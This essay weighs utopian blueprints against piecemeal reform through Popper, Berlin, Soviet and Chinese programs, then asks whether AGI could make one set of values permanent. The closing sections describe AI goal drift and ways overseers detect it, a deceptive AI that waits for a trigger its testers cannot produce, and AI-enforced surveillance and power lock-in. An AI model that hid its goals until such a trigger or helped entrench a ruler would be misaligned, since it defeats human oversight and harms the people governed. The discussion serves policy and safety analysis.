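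Cornelissen (2014) argues in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* that Popper's scientific method cannot justify a piecemeal reformer's choice of the most urgent evil any more than it can justify a utopia. Popper separated facts, which science can test, from decisions about what to pursue, and the reformer's choice is such a decision. Popper admitted that his trust in reasonable discussion rested on "an irrational faith". His best defense is that, in practice, a reformer who picks the wrong evil and takes a small step can still turn back.

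### Berlin's conflict of values

Under Popper's argument, a perfect society might exist even if people could never agree on it. Berlin denied that one was possible and explained why in a lecture, *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, which The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988.

Berlin noticed that the great philosophers he read as a student shared three assumptions: every real question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt the third. Machiavelli admired the proud, forceful citizens who built Rome, and pointed out that humble and forgiving Christians could not have done the same. He observed that a state could not have both sets of virtues, though he did not call the Christian ones false.

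Berlin saw the same kind of conflict between other values. If the strong are completely free, the weak are in danger, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. Each of these values is worth having for its own sake, so a society that gives up some of one to get more of another loses something of value. He concluded that a world containing every good thing was "conceptually incoherent", so no improvement in planning or technology could produce it.

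Suppose we could score societies from 0 to 100 on freedom and on equality, and the two scores could never add up to more than 120. One society scores 80 on freedom and 40 on equality, and another scores the reverse. People may reasonably disagree about which to prefer, but both are better than a society that scores 30 on each. Conflicts between values make a perfect society impossible, but they don't make every choice a matter of taste. Berlin likewise denied being a relativist and saw no justification for compromise over slavery.

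Berlin also explained that belief in a perfect society is dangerous because almost any sacrifice seems worth making for a plan that would make humanity happy forever. A planner who multiplies benefits by their probability will think that a 1 percent chance of saving ten billion people justifies killing up to 100 million. Berlin argued that only the sacrifice is certain. The planner can easily exaggerate both the benefit and its probability, and by the time anyone can prove him wrong, the victims are dead. Popper rejected this calculation altogether, because he thought nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness.

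Berlin recommended a "precarious equilibrium" in which governments trade off values case by case and put the prevention of extreme suffering first. He conceded that idealistic young people would find this rather dull.

### When small steps are not enough

Some injustices are so large that gradual reform prolongs them. Britain's abolition act of 1833 imposed a compulsory "apprenticeship" that kept most of the people it freed working for their former owners until 1838. A cautious reformer who wanted to study the effects of each step would have prolonged other people's forced labor.

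Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, argues that Popper offered a false choice between solving one problem at a time and rebuilding everything. Many problems are connected, so a reform that helps with one can make another worse. Alexander borrows the image of a landscape from evolutionary biology and uses height to represent how well a society works. Someone who only walks uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, a local optimum, even if there is a mountain across the valley.

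Ordzhonikidze's failed experiment of 1932 shows how this can happen, since he let factories find their own suppliers but left buyers with little reason to worry about cost. With made-up figures for output, the problem might look like this:

| | Planners choose suppliers | Managers choose suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| State covers losses | 100 | 90 |
| Factories can go bankrupt | 95 | 120 |

A piecemeal reformer who starts with an output of 100 and tries either change alone will see output fall and reverse the change. He will never reach 120, which requires both changes.

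The difficulty is knowing which reforms to combine. Twenty possible reforms make 190 pairs, and a large country could try many of those pairs in different regions. But they make more than a million packages of any size, too many to try. Alexander accepts that planners cannot know enough to redesign a whole society, so he recommends changing only a set of connected institutions.

He also accepts that conditions may get worse for a while before they improve. That is sometimes true, but a planner whose program was failing would say the same thing, and people living through the hardship cannot tell whether improvement will follow. They have some protection if the government announces beforehand how much hardship to expect and for how long, and if they can vote that government out.

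Voters had that power in Alexander's two examples, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's reforms in Britain after 1945. After the Conservatives returned to office in 1951, they sold most of the steel industry back to private owners but kept the National Health Service. Popper could claim much of both programs as piecemeal, since his own examples of piecemeal reform included health and unemployment insurance.

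Defenders of ambitious politics also question whether utopian aims caused the Soviet disasters. Russia was poor and had just been through a world war and a civil war. The Bolsheviks dispersed an elected assembly in January 1918, a decade before they began forcing peasants into collective farms, so the dictatorship came before the program that Popper's argument would blame for it. Alexander attributes the Soviet failure partly to the leaders' paranoia and partly to planners doing work that markets do better.

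Like China, India was poor and adopted five-year plans, beginning in 1951, but it kept elections and a fairly free press, and it had no famine on the scale of China's. This suggests that dictatorship did more harm than planning. War is a weaker explanation, because China's famine came in peacetime. Utopian aims probably still mattered, because although many dictators steal from farmers, few would try to reorganize how every farming family eats.

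Cornforth (1968) gave a different, Marxist reply in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, presenting Marxism as a scientific outlook that works out and tests its policies. Marx did mock detailed designs for socialism as utopian, but the Soviet and Chinese governments could hardly test their policies while they punished people for reporting the results.

### Plans that people can revise

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright wanted to keep the ambition of utopian thought without drawing up a blueprint for an ideal society. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he studied institutions that already put an ideal into practice, such as the worker-owned cooperatives at Mondragón in Spain and the residents' assemblies that helped decide how the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre spent part of its budget. He asked whether each arrangement was desirable, whether it would keep working as intended,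 and whether people could achieve it starting from existing conditions.

Real cases are better evidence than a blueprint, but they depend on outside conditions. Mondragón's cooperatives sell in ordinary markets, so their success does not show that a whole economy could run the same way. In Porto Alegre, the party that introduced the assemblies lost power, and later governments weakened them.

The economic historian Aaron Benanav has designed a whole economy whose goals can change. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov describes and criticizes the proposal in *Socialism After AI*, an essay in The Ideas Letter. Benanav thinks capitalism and Soviet socialism made the same mistake of pursuing a single measure, profit and output respectively. He wants an economy that pursues several goals, such as free time, care and a healthy environment, without reducing them to one number.

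People would receive non-tradable credits to spend on consumption. Firms would use points, a separate currency valid only for production and investment. They would still compete but could not keep their profits, and elected investment boards would decide which projects to fund. A public statistical system would show the trade-offs, such as how many homes the country could build if it also shortened the working week. A "Free Sector" of artists and associations would explore new values, and the public would revise the economy's criteria in light of experience.

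This design takes Berlin's point seriously, but people still have to choose when their goals conflict, and voting may not give a stable answer. Suppose three equal groups rank the goals like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Environment | Free time | Care |
| B | Free time | Care | Environment |
| C | Care | Environment | Free time |

Two of the three groups prefer the environment to free time, two prefer free time to care, and two prefer care to the environment. Whichever goal the board adopts, a majority would prefer another. The country could keep switching from one goal to the next, as Popper warned, even though nobody has behaved unreasonably. It could limit the harm by favoring projects that are useful under several rankings, such as well-insulated homes.

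Morozov mainly objects that Benanav treats technology as a neutral tool. In Benanav's scheme, people first decide what they value and then direct technology to serve it. But people also form values by using technology. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of daily life, and users are still forming opinions about machine-written prose while chatbots are already changing how they write. Galton's program raised a similar problem because it would have shaped the people who later judged it.

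Morozov adds that Benanav has not escaped the single criterion, because every decision must still go through the right democratic procedure. He prefers many separate experiments, such as a city that runs its own AI models for schools and clinics, or a network of archivists that trains models on endangered languages. He is right that a board cannot list in advance everything people will come to value. But somebody would have to divide money among his experiments and decide when to end them, so his proposal needs a procedure too.

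Morozov also argues that people without a plan are still subject to other people's visions. He describes Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs as builders of new worlds. Companies chose to make AI systems converse like a person, partly to encourage attachment. Scott had likewise noted that large-scale capitalism imposes uniformity. The comparison with state planning is limited because a chatbot is much easier to refuse than a grain quota, but it is closer when schools or employers require people to use the chatbot.

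### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a goal for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. The goal, which he calls viatopia, is an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares it to the position of a teenager who does not know what career she wants but knows that a good education will help.

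MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life is. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia.

He rejects utopianism because people in every generation have been confident about what the perfect society would be, and later generations have found the mistakes obvious. He expects our descendants would find any utopia we design today abhorrent. But he also thinks piecemeal reform is not enough if many huge problems arrive at once, because it gives no way to rank them. For instance, governments may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to improve security and cooperation.

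Popper could count a risk of catastrophe among the urgent evils, since he warned in 1947 that nuclear weapons might destroy civilization. His approach differs more from MacAskill's when nobody is suffering yet. If governments permanently divided up the resources of space, they might harm no one alive today. A reformer who looks for present misery would have little reason to object, but MacAskill would object because the decision closes off options.

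### How small the target may be

The case for viatopia is stronger if good futures are hard to reach by luck. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), compares humanity to a ship looking for an island. The crew may find a large island without good navigation, but they will probably miss a small one. The essay defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90 percent of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least half.

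One reason the island may be small is that a single serious flaw can spoil an otherwise good society, as slavery did in rich and cultured states whose citizens saw nothing wrong with it. We can represent this by multiplying factors together:

value = factor 1 × factor 2 × factor 3

The factors might be freedom, the treatment of animals and the way people share resources. If each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and they do not affect one another, the chances are as follows:

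| Number of factors | At least half of the best value | At least 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.02% |

These figures depend heavily on multiplying the three factors. If we average them instead, the chance of reaching half of the best value is 50 percent rather than 3 percent. Someone who thinks a society's virtues can make up for its vices should therefore expect a larger share of possible societies to reach that level. The table also leaves out deliberate efforts to improve society, although people sometimes notice and correct moral failures.

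Berlin would question whether the set of near-best futures has a definite size. Saying that one future has 90 percent of another's value requires a common scale, and he did not think values such as liberty and mercy had one. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by adding "if applicable" to their percentages. But if several very different futures are good in ways that nobody can compare, a government may not be able to use "near-best" to choose among them.

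The size of the target also affects how much effort to spend on improving the future as opposed to surviving. If S is the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe and F is the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible one, then

gain from perfecting the future ÷ gain from ensuring survival = S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

MacAskill suggests illustrative values of 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F, which make the first gain 36 times as large as the second. If F is also 80 percent, the two gains are equal. He does not conclude that improving the future should always come first, since it may be much harder.

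Numbers this large could lead a planner to make the sacrifices Berlin warned about. MacAskill tries to prevent this by saying that his view does not require people to maximize the good by any means, and that he would not abandon common sense when an abstract argument recommends something harmful. But these limits come from his other moral beliefs, and a government could adopt viatopia as its goal without sharing those beliefs. Soviet leaders also described their society as a stage on the way to something better.

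### Whether the list is a fixed vision

MacAskill bases his description of viatopia on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that some goods, such as health and freedom of thought, are useful to people whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have such goods too, including material abundance, scientific and technological capability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low risk of catastrophe.

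Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods help with some ways of life more than others, and the same is true of the goods on MacAskill's list. Almost everyone has reason to want peace. Abundance and advanced technology are less neutral, because a religious community that values simplicity, or people who want to leave most of the Earth wild, may find it harder to live as they wish in a rich industrial society. Technology also gives its owners more power to impose their values on others, which could close off options the list is meant to keep open.

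MacAskill adds conditions for making good decisions, including debates in which better arguments win over time. People with different values may disagree about which arguments are better, so this condition shares the weakness Morozov found in Benanav's procedures. A society could meet every measurable item on the list, such as low risk and high income, and still not know whether it was on track for a near-best future.

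The list is still a much looser guide than a blueprint, and MacAskill calls it provisional. It would become a fixed goal only if the people in charge stopped others from revising it. The stability item could lead them to do so, since he wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overturn. Institutions need some protection, or the first faction to gain enough power could end the debate by force. But the same protection will hinder people trying to correct any mistakes the founders made. *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Founders could apply this to their own institutions by having them expire on a set date unless people vote to renew them.

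## What stopped or reversed the programs

The Soviet and Chinese programs had no set end date, but they ended or changed course. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have made governments unstable: outside intervention, the aging and death of leaders, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. The sparrow campaign and the Siberian river plan suggest a fifth, criticism from experts and the public. These causes overlap, since critics may have to wait for a leader to die before anyone in power listens.

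### War, rebellion and social change

Foreign armies ended the Nazi program. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and forced the population into farm labor until Vietnam invaded and drove the regime from the capital in January 1979.

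Both governments had attacked their neighbors first. Nobody invaded the Soviet Union in 1933 or China in 1960 to stop a famine, and the foreign troops who intervened in Russia's civil war had failed to remove the Bolsheviks. A government that harms mainly its own people is fairly safe from being removed by foreign invasion, especially if it has nuclear weapons.

Rebellions sometimes forced a retreat even when the rebels lost. Lenin gave up grain seizures in March 1921, while sailors at the Kronstadt naval base and peasants in several provinces were in revolt. The army still crushed the revolts. In 1930, after peasants rioted against collectivization, Stalin let many of them leave the collective farms, but he soon resumed the campaign.

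The actions of leaders and soldiers mattered more than hunger, which brought down neither government. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping, China's chief reformer, sided with the hard-liners, and the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. In August 1991 hard-liners in Moscow tried to seize power from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The New York Review of Books suggested soon afterward that the communist system might have survived if Gorbachev had joined them.

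In the democracies, social change mattered more than invasion or a leader's death. Legislators in Virginia and Sweden abandoned compulsory sterilization only in the 1970s, after Nazi crimes had discredited eugenics and attitudes toward patients' rights had changed. As for technology, some critics of George Orwell's *1984* argue that photocopiers and fax machines weakened communist governments by helping people organize and learn about life abroad. Caplan accepts that this may have happened but doubts that we can infer much from it about later inventions.

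### After Stalin and Mao

Stalin's death in March 1953 ended the mass terror, but the leadership still pursued enormous projects. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, kept the one-party state and the planned economy but killed far fewer people. He released most of the forced laborers, readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the party and allowed Alexander Solzhenitsyn to publish some of his work. But he also plowed up the steppe, protected Lysenko and promised communism by 1980.

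In October 1964 other party leaders removed Khrushchev peacefully. They suppressed public discussion of the party's past mistakes but did not bring back mass killing. Because Khrushchev could no longer protect Lysenko, biology became freer even as the leadership restricted political freedom.

As the leadership aged, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the party then chose Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms grew beyond his control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan believes the party could have avoided this by considering only hard-line candidates.

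China changed faster. Mao died in September 1976, and within about two years Deng was the country's most powerful leader. He played down ideology, allowed families to farm for themselves and gradually introduced markets.

The deaths of Stalin and Mao, however, came much too late to help the people who were starving in 1933 or 1960. The Soviet famine was over by 1934 and the Chinese one by 1962, while each leader was still in power.

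### Testing the effect of a leader's death

The effect of a change of leader is hard to measure because leaders often lose power when the economy is already in trouble. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. For each leader, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

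Growth varies a lot from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in these countries. Two five-year averages would therefore typically differ by

√(2 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

even if leaders had no influence. Jones and Olken found that the squared differences around leaders' deaths were 31 percent larger than chance would produce. If the quality of one leader tells us nothing about the next, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds

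√(0.31 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

to annual growth. As a check, they moved the dates of death back by five or six years, and the effect disappeared.

| Leaders who died | Average change in annual growth | Estimated effect of a leader one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Autocrats | +0.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Democrats | −0.5 points | None detected |

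Growth improved after some dictators' deaths and worsened after others, so the average change is close to zero. A dictator's death therefore makes change more likely, but not necessarily for the better.

Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found strong effects in countries without political parties and none in countries that had them, perhaps because a party limits what a leader can do or replaces him with someone similar. Applying their results to communist states is therefore risky, although China is one of their most striking examples, with average growth of 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. They also measured growth, which a new leader can improve without giving up his predecessor's goals.

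Single cases are weak evidence. Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution separately in *Leader Value Added* and found that few had a statistically significant effect. Leaders can still matter as a group, even if we cannot tell which ones made a difference.

### How long an ageless dictator would rule

The futurist Anders Sandberg estimated that without aging, authoritarian rulers would stay in power only about four years longer on average, on top of the usual 12 or so. He described the estimate in Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). He had used a database of political leaders to model how the risk of losing power changes with age. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most are removed by the ambitious people around them. Sandberg was disagreeing with Caplan, who,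 according to the episode, saw an 80 percent chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

The two estimates are far apart. If a ruler faced the same risk every year, an average reign of 16 years would mean a risk of about 6 percent a year. He would have about a 1.5 percent chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death to the interview. To have an 80 percent chance, he would need a yearly risk of about a third of 1 percent.

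Stalin was not an average dictator, though. Sandberg found that the risk is high at first and falls as a ruler gets rid of his competitors, and by 1953 Stalin had been doing that for more than two decades. But his colleagues began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death, so some of them had probably disagreed with him silently, and nobody knows how long they would have stayed silent if he had lived.

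The four-year average is reassuring about typical dictators, but it is a poor guide to the rare ruler who has made himself almost impossible to remove. It may also be out of date. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. If more dictators now stay in power until old age, a cure for aging would lengthen their rule by more than the older data suggest.

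### Richer neighbors

Caplan argues that new communist leaders often softened their predecessors' policies because they could see how other people lived. Free countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to visit them. A government could prevent this by cutting off contact, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, and it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

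Soviet leaders had invited the comparison with capitalism. Lenin said in 1919 that the productivity of labor was "the principal thing for the victory of the new social system" (quoted in Popov 2018, *How the Soviet elite lost faith in socialism in the 1980s*). By the 1980s Soviet officials could see that their system was not outperforming capitalism by this measure.

The timing is a problem for Caplan's argument, because the West had been richer all along. In 1931 Stalin cited Soviet backwardness as a reason to industrialize faster, and Mao began the Great Leap Forward with a promise to overtake Britain in steel. Comparison with richer countries can thus encourage a total program as well as discredit one. It probably discredits a program more once the leaders have tried their own method for decades and are still behind.

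North Korea is another difficulty for Caplan's argument. It has survived for decades next to a far richer South Korea, and power has passed twice from father to son. Caplan expects isolated countries to last for a few generations before their neighbors overwhelm them, so North Korea does not refute him yet, and its nuclear weapons may delay the outcome he predicts. There are also few cases to learn from, and Caplan himself counts the whole Soviet bloc's collapse as basically one observation because the events were so closely connected.

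### The plan to turn the northern rivers south

Yakov Demchenko, a graduate of Kyiv University, first proposed sending Siberian water to Central Asia in 1868, according to Fergana, a news agency that covers the region. He imagined a new Mediterranean between Europe and Asia. Stalin showed little interest when a scientist suggested the idea to him in 1948. But Central Asia's cotton fields needed more and more water, and in 1970 a government decree called for diverting up to 25 cubic kilometers a year by 1985.

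From 1976 to 1986, more than 160 organizations worked on the project and produced 50 volumes of documents. The main canal was to be 2,550 kilometers long and up to 300 meters wide, at a cost of 32.8 billion rubles. A separate branch would have sent water from other northern rivers into the Volga. In the early 1970s, engineers set off three nuclear charges to start digging a canal for this branch, and the lake created by the blasts is still radioactive.

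Central Asian scientists had a serious argument for the diversion. *The Project Does Not Brook Dilettantism*, an article from Uzbekistan's Academy of Sciences in April 1982, warned that local rivers would soon have no more water to supply and that the growth of irrigated land would then slow sharply. The state was counting on the region's farms for food.

Opponents could also publish their doubts. A month earlier, *The Idea Is Intriguing, But …* had reminded readers that the party congress wanted planning to follow scientific research. Five divisions of the Soviet Academy of Sciences sent the leadership reports on design flaws and extreme environmental risks. Critics warned that the project would flood ancient towns, harm fishing and perhaps change the weather worldwide. Central Asia Climate Portal's *The project to divert Siberian rivers to Central Asia is being revived* lists seven writers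 who signed a protest letter in the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, including Valentin Rasputin, known for his stories about Siberian villages that dams had flooded.

The warning about the world's weather was probably the weakest of these. The large Siberian rivers carry about 3,000 cubic kilometers a year, and the canal would have taken less than 1 percent of that, although a larger share of the Ob's water. Doubts about the cost and about farms' water use were stronger. Fergana reports that Central Asia now loses about 35 cubic kilometers a year through inefficient irrigation. If losses were similar in the 1980s, repairing the existing canals could have saved more water than the new one would have delivered.

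These arguments did not stop the project at first. Prime Minister Kosygin opposed it too, but he died in 1980. According to the Los Angeles Times, the party's Central Committee approved the plan in November 1984, under General Secretary Konstantin Chernenko. Chernenko died four months later, and Gorbachev took over. Gosplan dropped the plan in March 1986, and the party and government formally stopped the work that August.

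Fergana says the canal was cancelled chiefly for economic reasons, while the Los Angeles Times thought the decision reflected Gorbachev's wishes. Both are plausible, since a new leader who wanted to use resources better had little reason to pay for his predecessors' canal. Critics had made many of their arguments before the plan was approved in 1984, so criticism alone cannot explain why it was cancelled in 1986. But the criticism gave Gorbachev good reasons to cancel, and the writers' campaign probably made it easier. The project was also relatively cheap to abandon, because most of the canal had not been built.

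Not everyone saw the cancellation as a victory. In *Perestroika*, a Marxist critique of Gorbachev's reforms, Marcy took the ecological objections seriously but thought the dispute was also a struggle between the country's developed north and its poorer south. Central Asian leaders lost a project they had waited years for, and the Aral Sea continued to shrink.

The idea of diverting Siberian rivers returned in November 2025, when the Russian Academy of Sciences announced work on a pipeline version that might cost $100 billion. In *Unlike in Soviet Times, Siberian River Diversion Now ‘More a Political Slogan*, Goble (2026) quotes the Siberian water scientist Aleksandr Puzanov as saying that the Soviet government at least set up a network of research centers to study the question.

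### Local trials in China

China's Communist Party changed how it made policy without giving up power. Frank and colleagues write that after the failures of central planning, the leadership began in 1978 to move away from national campaigns and try policies out gradually.

In 1978 families in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui, secretly divided the collective's land among themselves. Each household agreed to deliver its share of the state's quota and keep the rest. Anhui had suffered terribly in the famine, and its party secretary, Wan Li, let such arrangements continue although national policy still opposed them. Harvests improved, other provinces copied the system, and by the end of 1983 nearly all farming households were using it. In 1958, by contrast, the party had put almost the entire countryside into communes within months, before anyone could know how they would work.

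The party tested foreign investment in a similar way, opening four special economic zones on the southern coast in 1980. If the zones had failed, most of the country would have been little affected. This was close to Popper's piecemeal engineering, although he expected dictatorships like this one to be bad at learning from their mistakes.

Local trials can still give misleading results, because an official who wants a policy to succeed can test it in a prosperous county and send extra money. The Chinese Communist Party also restricted what could be tested. It let provinces experiment with farming and trade, but never with being governed by another party. It also continued to run national campaigns. In 1980 it began limiting most urban couples to one child, a policy it kept for 35 years, and local officials forced women to have abortions and sterilizations to meet birth quotas.

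## Whether advanced AI could make one set of values permanent

The failed programs ended or changed course because of people. Colleagues outlived Stalin and Mao, soldiers took sides, and officials sometimes changed their minds because of a report. *AGI and Lock-in* considers a government that no longer depends on people in these ways, and argues that AGI would make it possible to keep a set of values in force for millions of years. The government could store the values without losing detail, run institutions that carry them out faithfully, and, if powerful enough, stop anyone from disrupting those institutions.

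### Storing values without loss

The founders of earlier states and religions could leave only texts, so after their deaths nobody could ask them about dilemmas they had not foreseen. A government with AGI could store an artificial mind that had spent years learning what its founders wanted, and restart it whenever a hard case came up. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

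Computers also make mistakes, since radiation or a worn part can flip a bit, the 0 or 1 in which a machine stores data. The remedy is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a bit fails independently with probability p = 0.01, the majority of three copies is wrong only when at least two fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

Two extra copies therefore make an error about 34 times rarer. With five copies, the probability falls to about 0.00001.

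In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a coauthor estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data intact for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and that the computer resets every copy of the data to match the majority once a day.

| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of having survived unchanged |
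| 3 | A million or more errors in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

To guard against earthquakes and careless staff, he would keep five such sets in different places, which takes 25 times the original space. Storing all of a civilization's data this way would be a heavy burden, but storing a few crucial files, such as the minds that make its decisions, would not.

These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single bad software update corrupts every copy, the risk of failure is at least that high, however many copies there are.

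### Why stored values could still drift

A perfect record of an AI's original values does not ensure that the working AI will keep following them. An AI that runs an army or an economy has to learn new facts and skills. Error correction ensures that the computer processes this information correctly, but correct processing can still change the system's values. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that have no clear boundary with the rest of our thinking. If an AGI's values are built the same way, anything it learns might shift them slightly. Changes in the world can also change the meaning of a goal. If a person made a thousand digital copies of himself, an AI ordered to preserve democracy would have to decide how many votes he gets.

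*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several ways to prevent or detect drift in an AI's goals. For an important decision, the government could restart the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and give several copies the evidence in different orders to see whether they agree. It could periodically reset AIs with routine jobs to a tested state. An AI working as an engineer might need to study a problem for a long time, so a copy that had spent less time on it would approve each design. Supervisors might also use tools that read an AI's internal computations to detect a change in its goals without being exposed to the argument that caused it.

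If none of this were enough, the government could stop technological progress altogether, or forbid its AIs to think about philosophy. It could then keep even an incoherent set of values by never examining them.

A reader in the online discussion raised a good objection. An AI might be convinced by an argument for a better way to pursue its goal when the argument exploits a flaw in how all the copies reason. The copies would then vote unanimously for the mistake, because majority voting removes only independent errors, whether in reasoning or in storage. The author who replied agreed that a civilization that keeps thinking about its values can't be sure its thinking is correct. He expected a competent and open-minded civilization to succeed, but a government that wants permanence is unlikely to be open-minded.

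Testing can also miss a deceptive AI, which could wait to misbehave until it saw a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Supervisors could watch the AI more closely whenever it encountered something unfamiliar, but only if they recognized the situation as unfamiliar.

### Holding on to power

The third step assumes a dominant institution, one whose military and economic power nobody can challenge. Loyal AI systems would do all of the institution's work, so a strike or mutiny could not bring it down.

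The institution could also afford to watch everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, an AI that watched one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year, far more than most people earn. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Two more decades at those rates would cut the annual cost to between about $1 and $2,400. The institution might need much less surveillance than this, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

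Natural disasters would be a smaller threat to it than to us. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption kills mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. The paper makes an exception for alien civilizations, which could be stronger than ours when we meet them.

### Feasible but not necessarily likely

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that permanent values are feasible but leaves open whether anyone would choose them. It acknowledges that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not later change. It expresses more confidence in storage and defense than in faithful execution, because nobody can list every possible source of drift.

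MacAskill goes further in his essay for Forethought, arguing that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely this century. He points out that a ruler would not need the full technology at the start. A world government that could hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20 years, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A government can last indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough. If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period of about 1,000 years, its chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and that chance approaches zero as more periods pass. If the risk starts at 10 percent but halves each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. MacAskill's argument assumes that AI will allow a ruler to keep reducing this risk.

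### Which exits would remain

AGI would not affect all the historical exits equally.

| Past exit | Likely effect of AGI | What could keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign invasion or influence | Closes it if one power rules the world, and weakens it if defense becomes much easier than attack | Several powers that can still put pressure on one another |
| Death of the leader | Closes it if the leader stops aging or hands power to an AI | Limits on how long anyone may rule |
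| Rebellion | Closes it if loyal machines replace soldiers and police | Essential jobs that people still do |
| Technological and social change | Widens it at first, then narrows it as fewer inventions remain | New generations that form their own values |
| Criticism | Leaves it open for methods but can close it for the goal | A goal that people are allowed to revise |

MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have trained AIs to imitate him and put a copy in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army and police. This regime might be unstable because the copies would have good reason to fear one another. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person can come into conflict. A ruler who wanted his policies to outlast him would be safer using an AI designed to serve a cause, with no interest in its own position.

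Ending rebellion may do more to keep dictators in power than ending death, since most dictators are overthrown by the people around them. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Machines that obeyed any order from their commander would have gone in. But a country could also build military AI that refuses to take part in a coup, which would make seizing power harder. AI's effect on rebellion depends on whose orders the machines follow, and people will decide that before the crisis.

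MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator could then end social change by filling the world with citizens who sincerely approved of him, and he would have no need to spy on them.

### Better execution of a bad goal

AI could correct many of the errors that ruined earlier programs, but if a program's goal was wrong to begin with, those corrections would make it do more damage.

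| Weakness of past programs | What reliable AI could improve | What happens if the goal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and local officials lied | Inspectors with no career to protect measure output directly | People can no longer hide food or evade orders |
| Plans were inconsistent | Faster calculation leaves fewer shortages | The state wastes less of what it takes |
| Experts were afraid to speak | Advisers who do not fear prison report problems | They report only problems with the method |
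| Quotas ignored the harvest | Targets change as soon as conditions do | The state also takes any surplus from a good year |
| Damage was hard to undo | Better forecasts give earlier warning | Faster work leaves less time to stop |

In the earlier example of grain quotas, Region A delivered 220 units and was left with 10 fewer than its people needed. Its people could survive by hiding 10 units and delivering only 210. An AI inspector would find the hidden grain. If it reported to a government that wanted everyone to eat, the government could lower the quota to 210, and nobody would need to hide grain. If the government cared only about getting 220 units, it would take the hidden grain and the region would starve.

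People also need time to correct an error. Mao received the scientists' report on sparrows more than a year after the mass killing began. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and their institutions make decisions no faster than before. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. AI advisers might make up for some of the lost time if their users could tell good advice from bad.

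### How reliably AI models follow intended values

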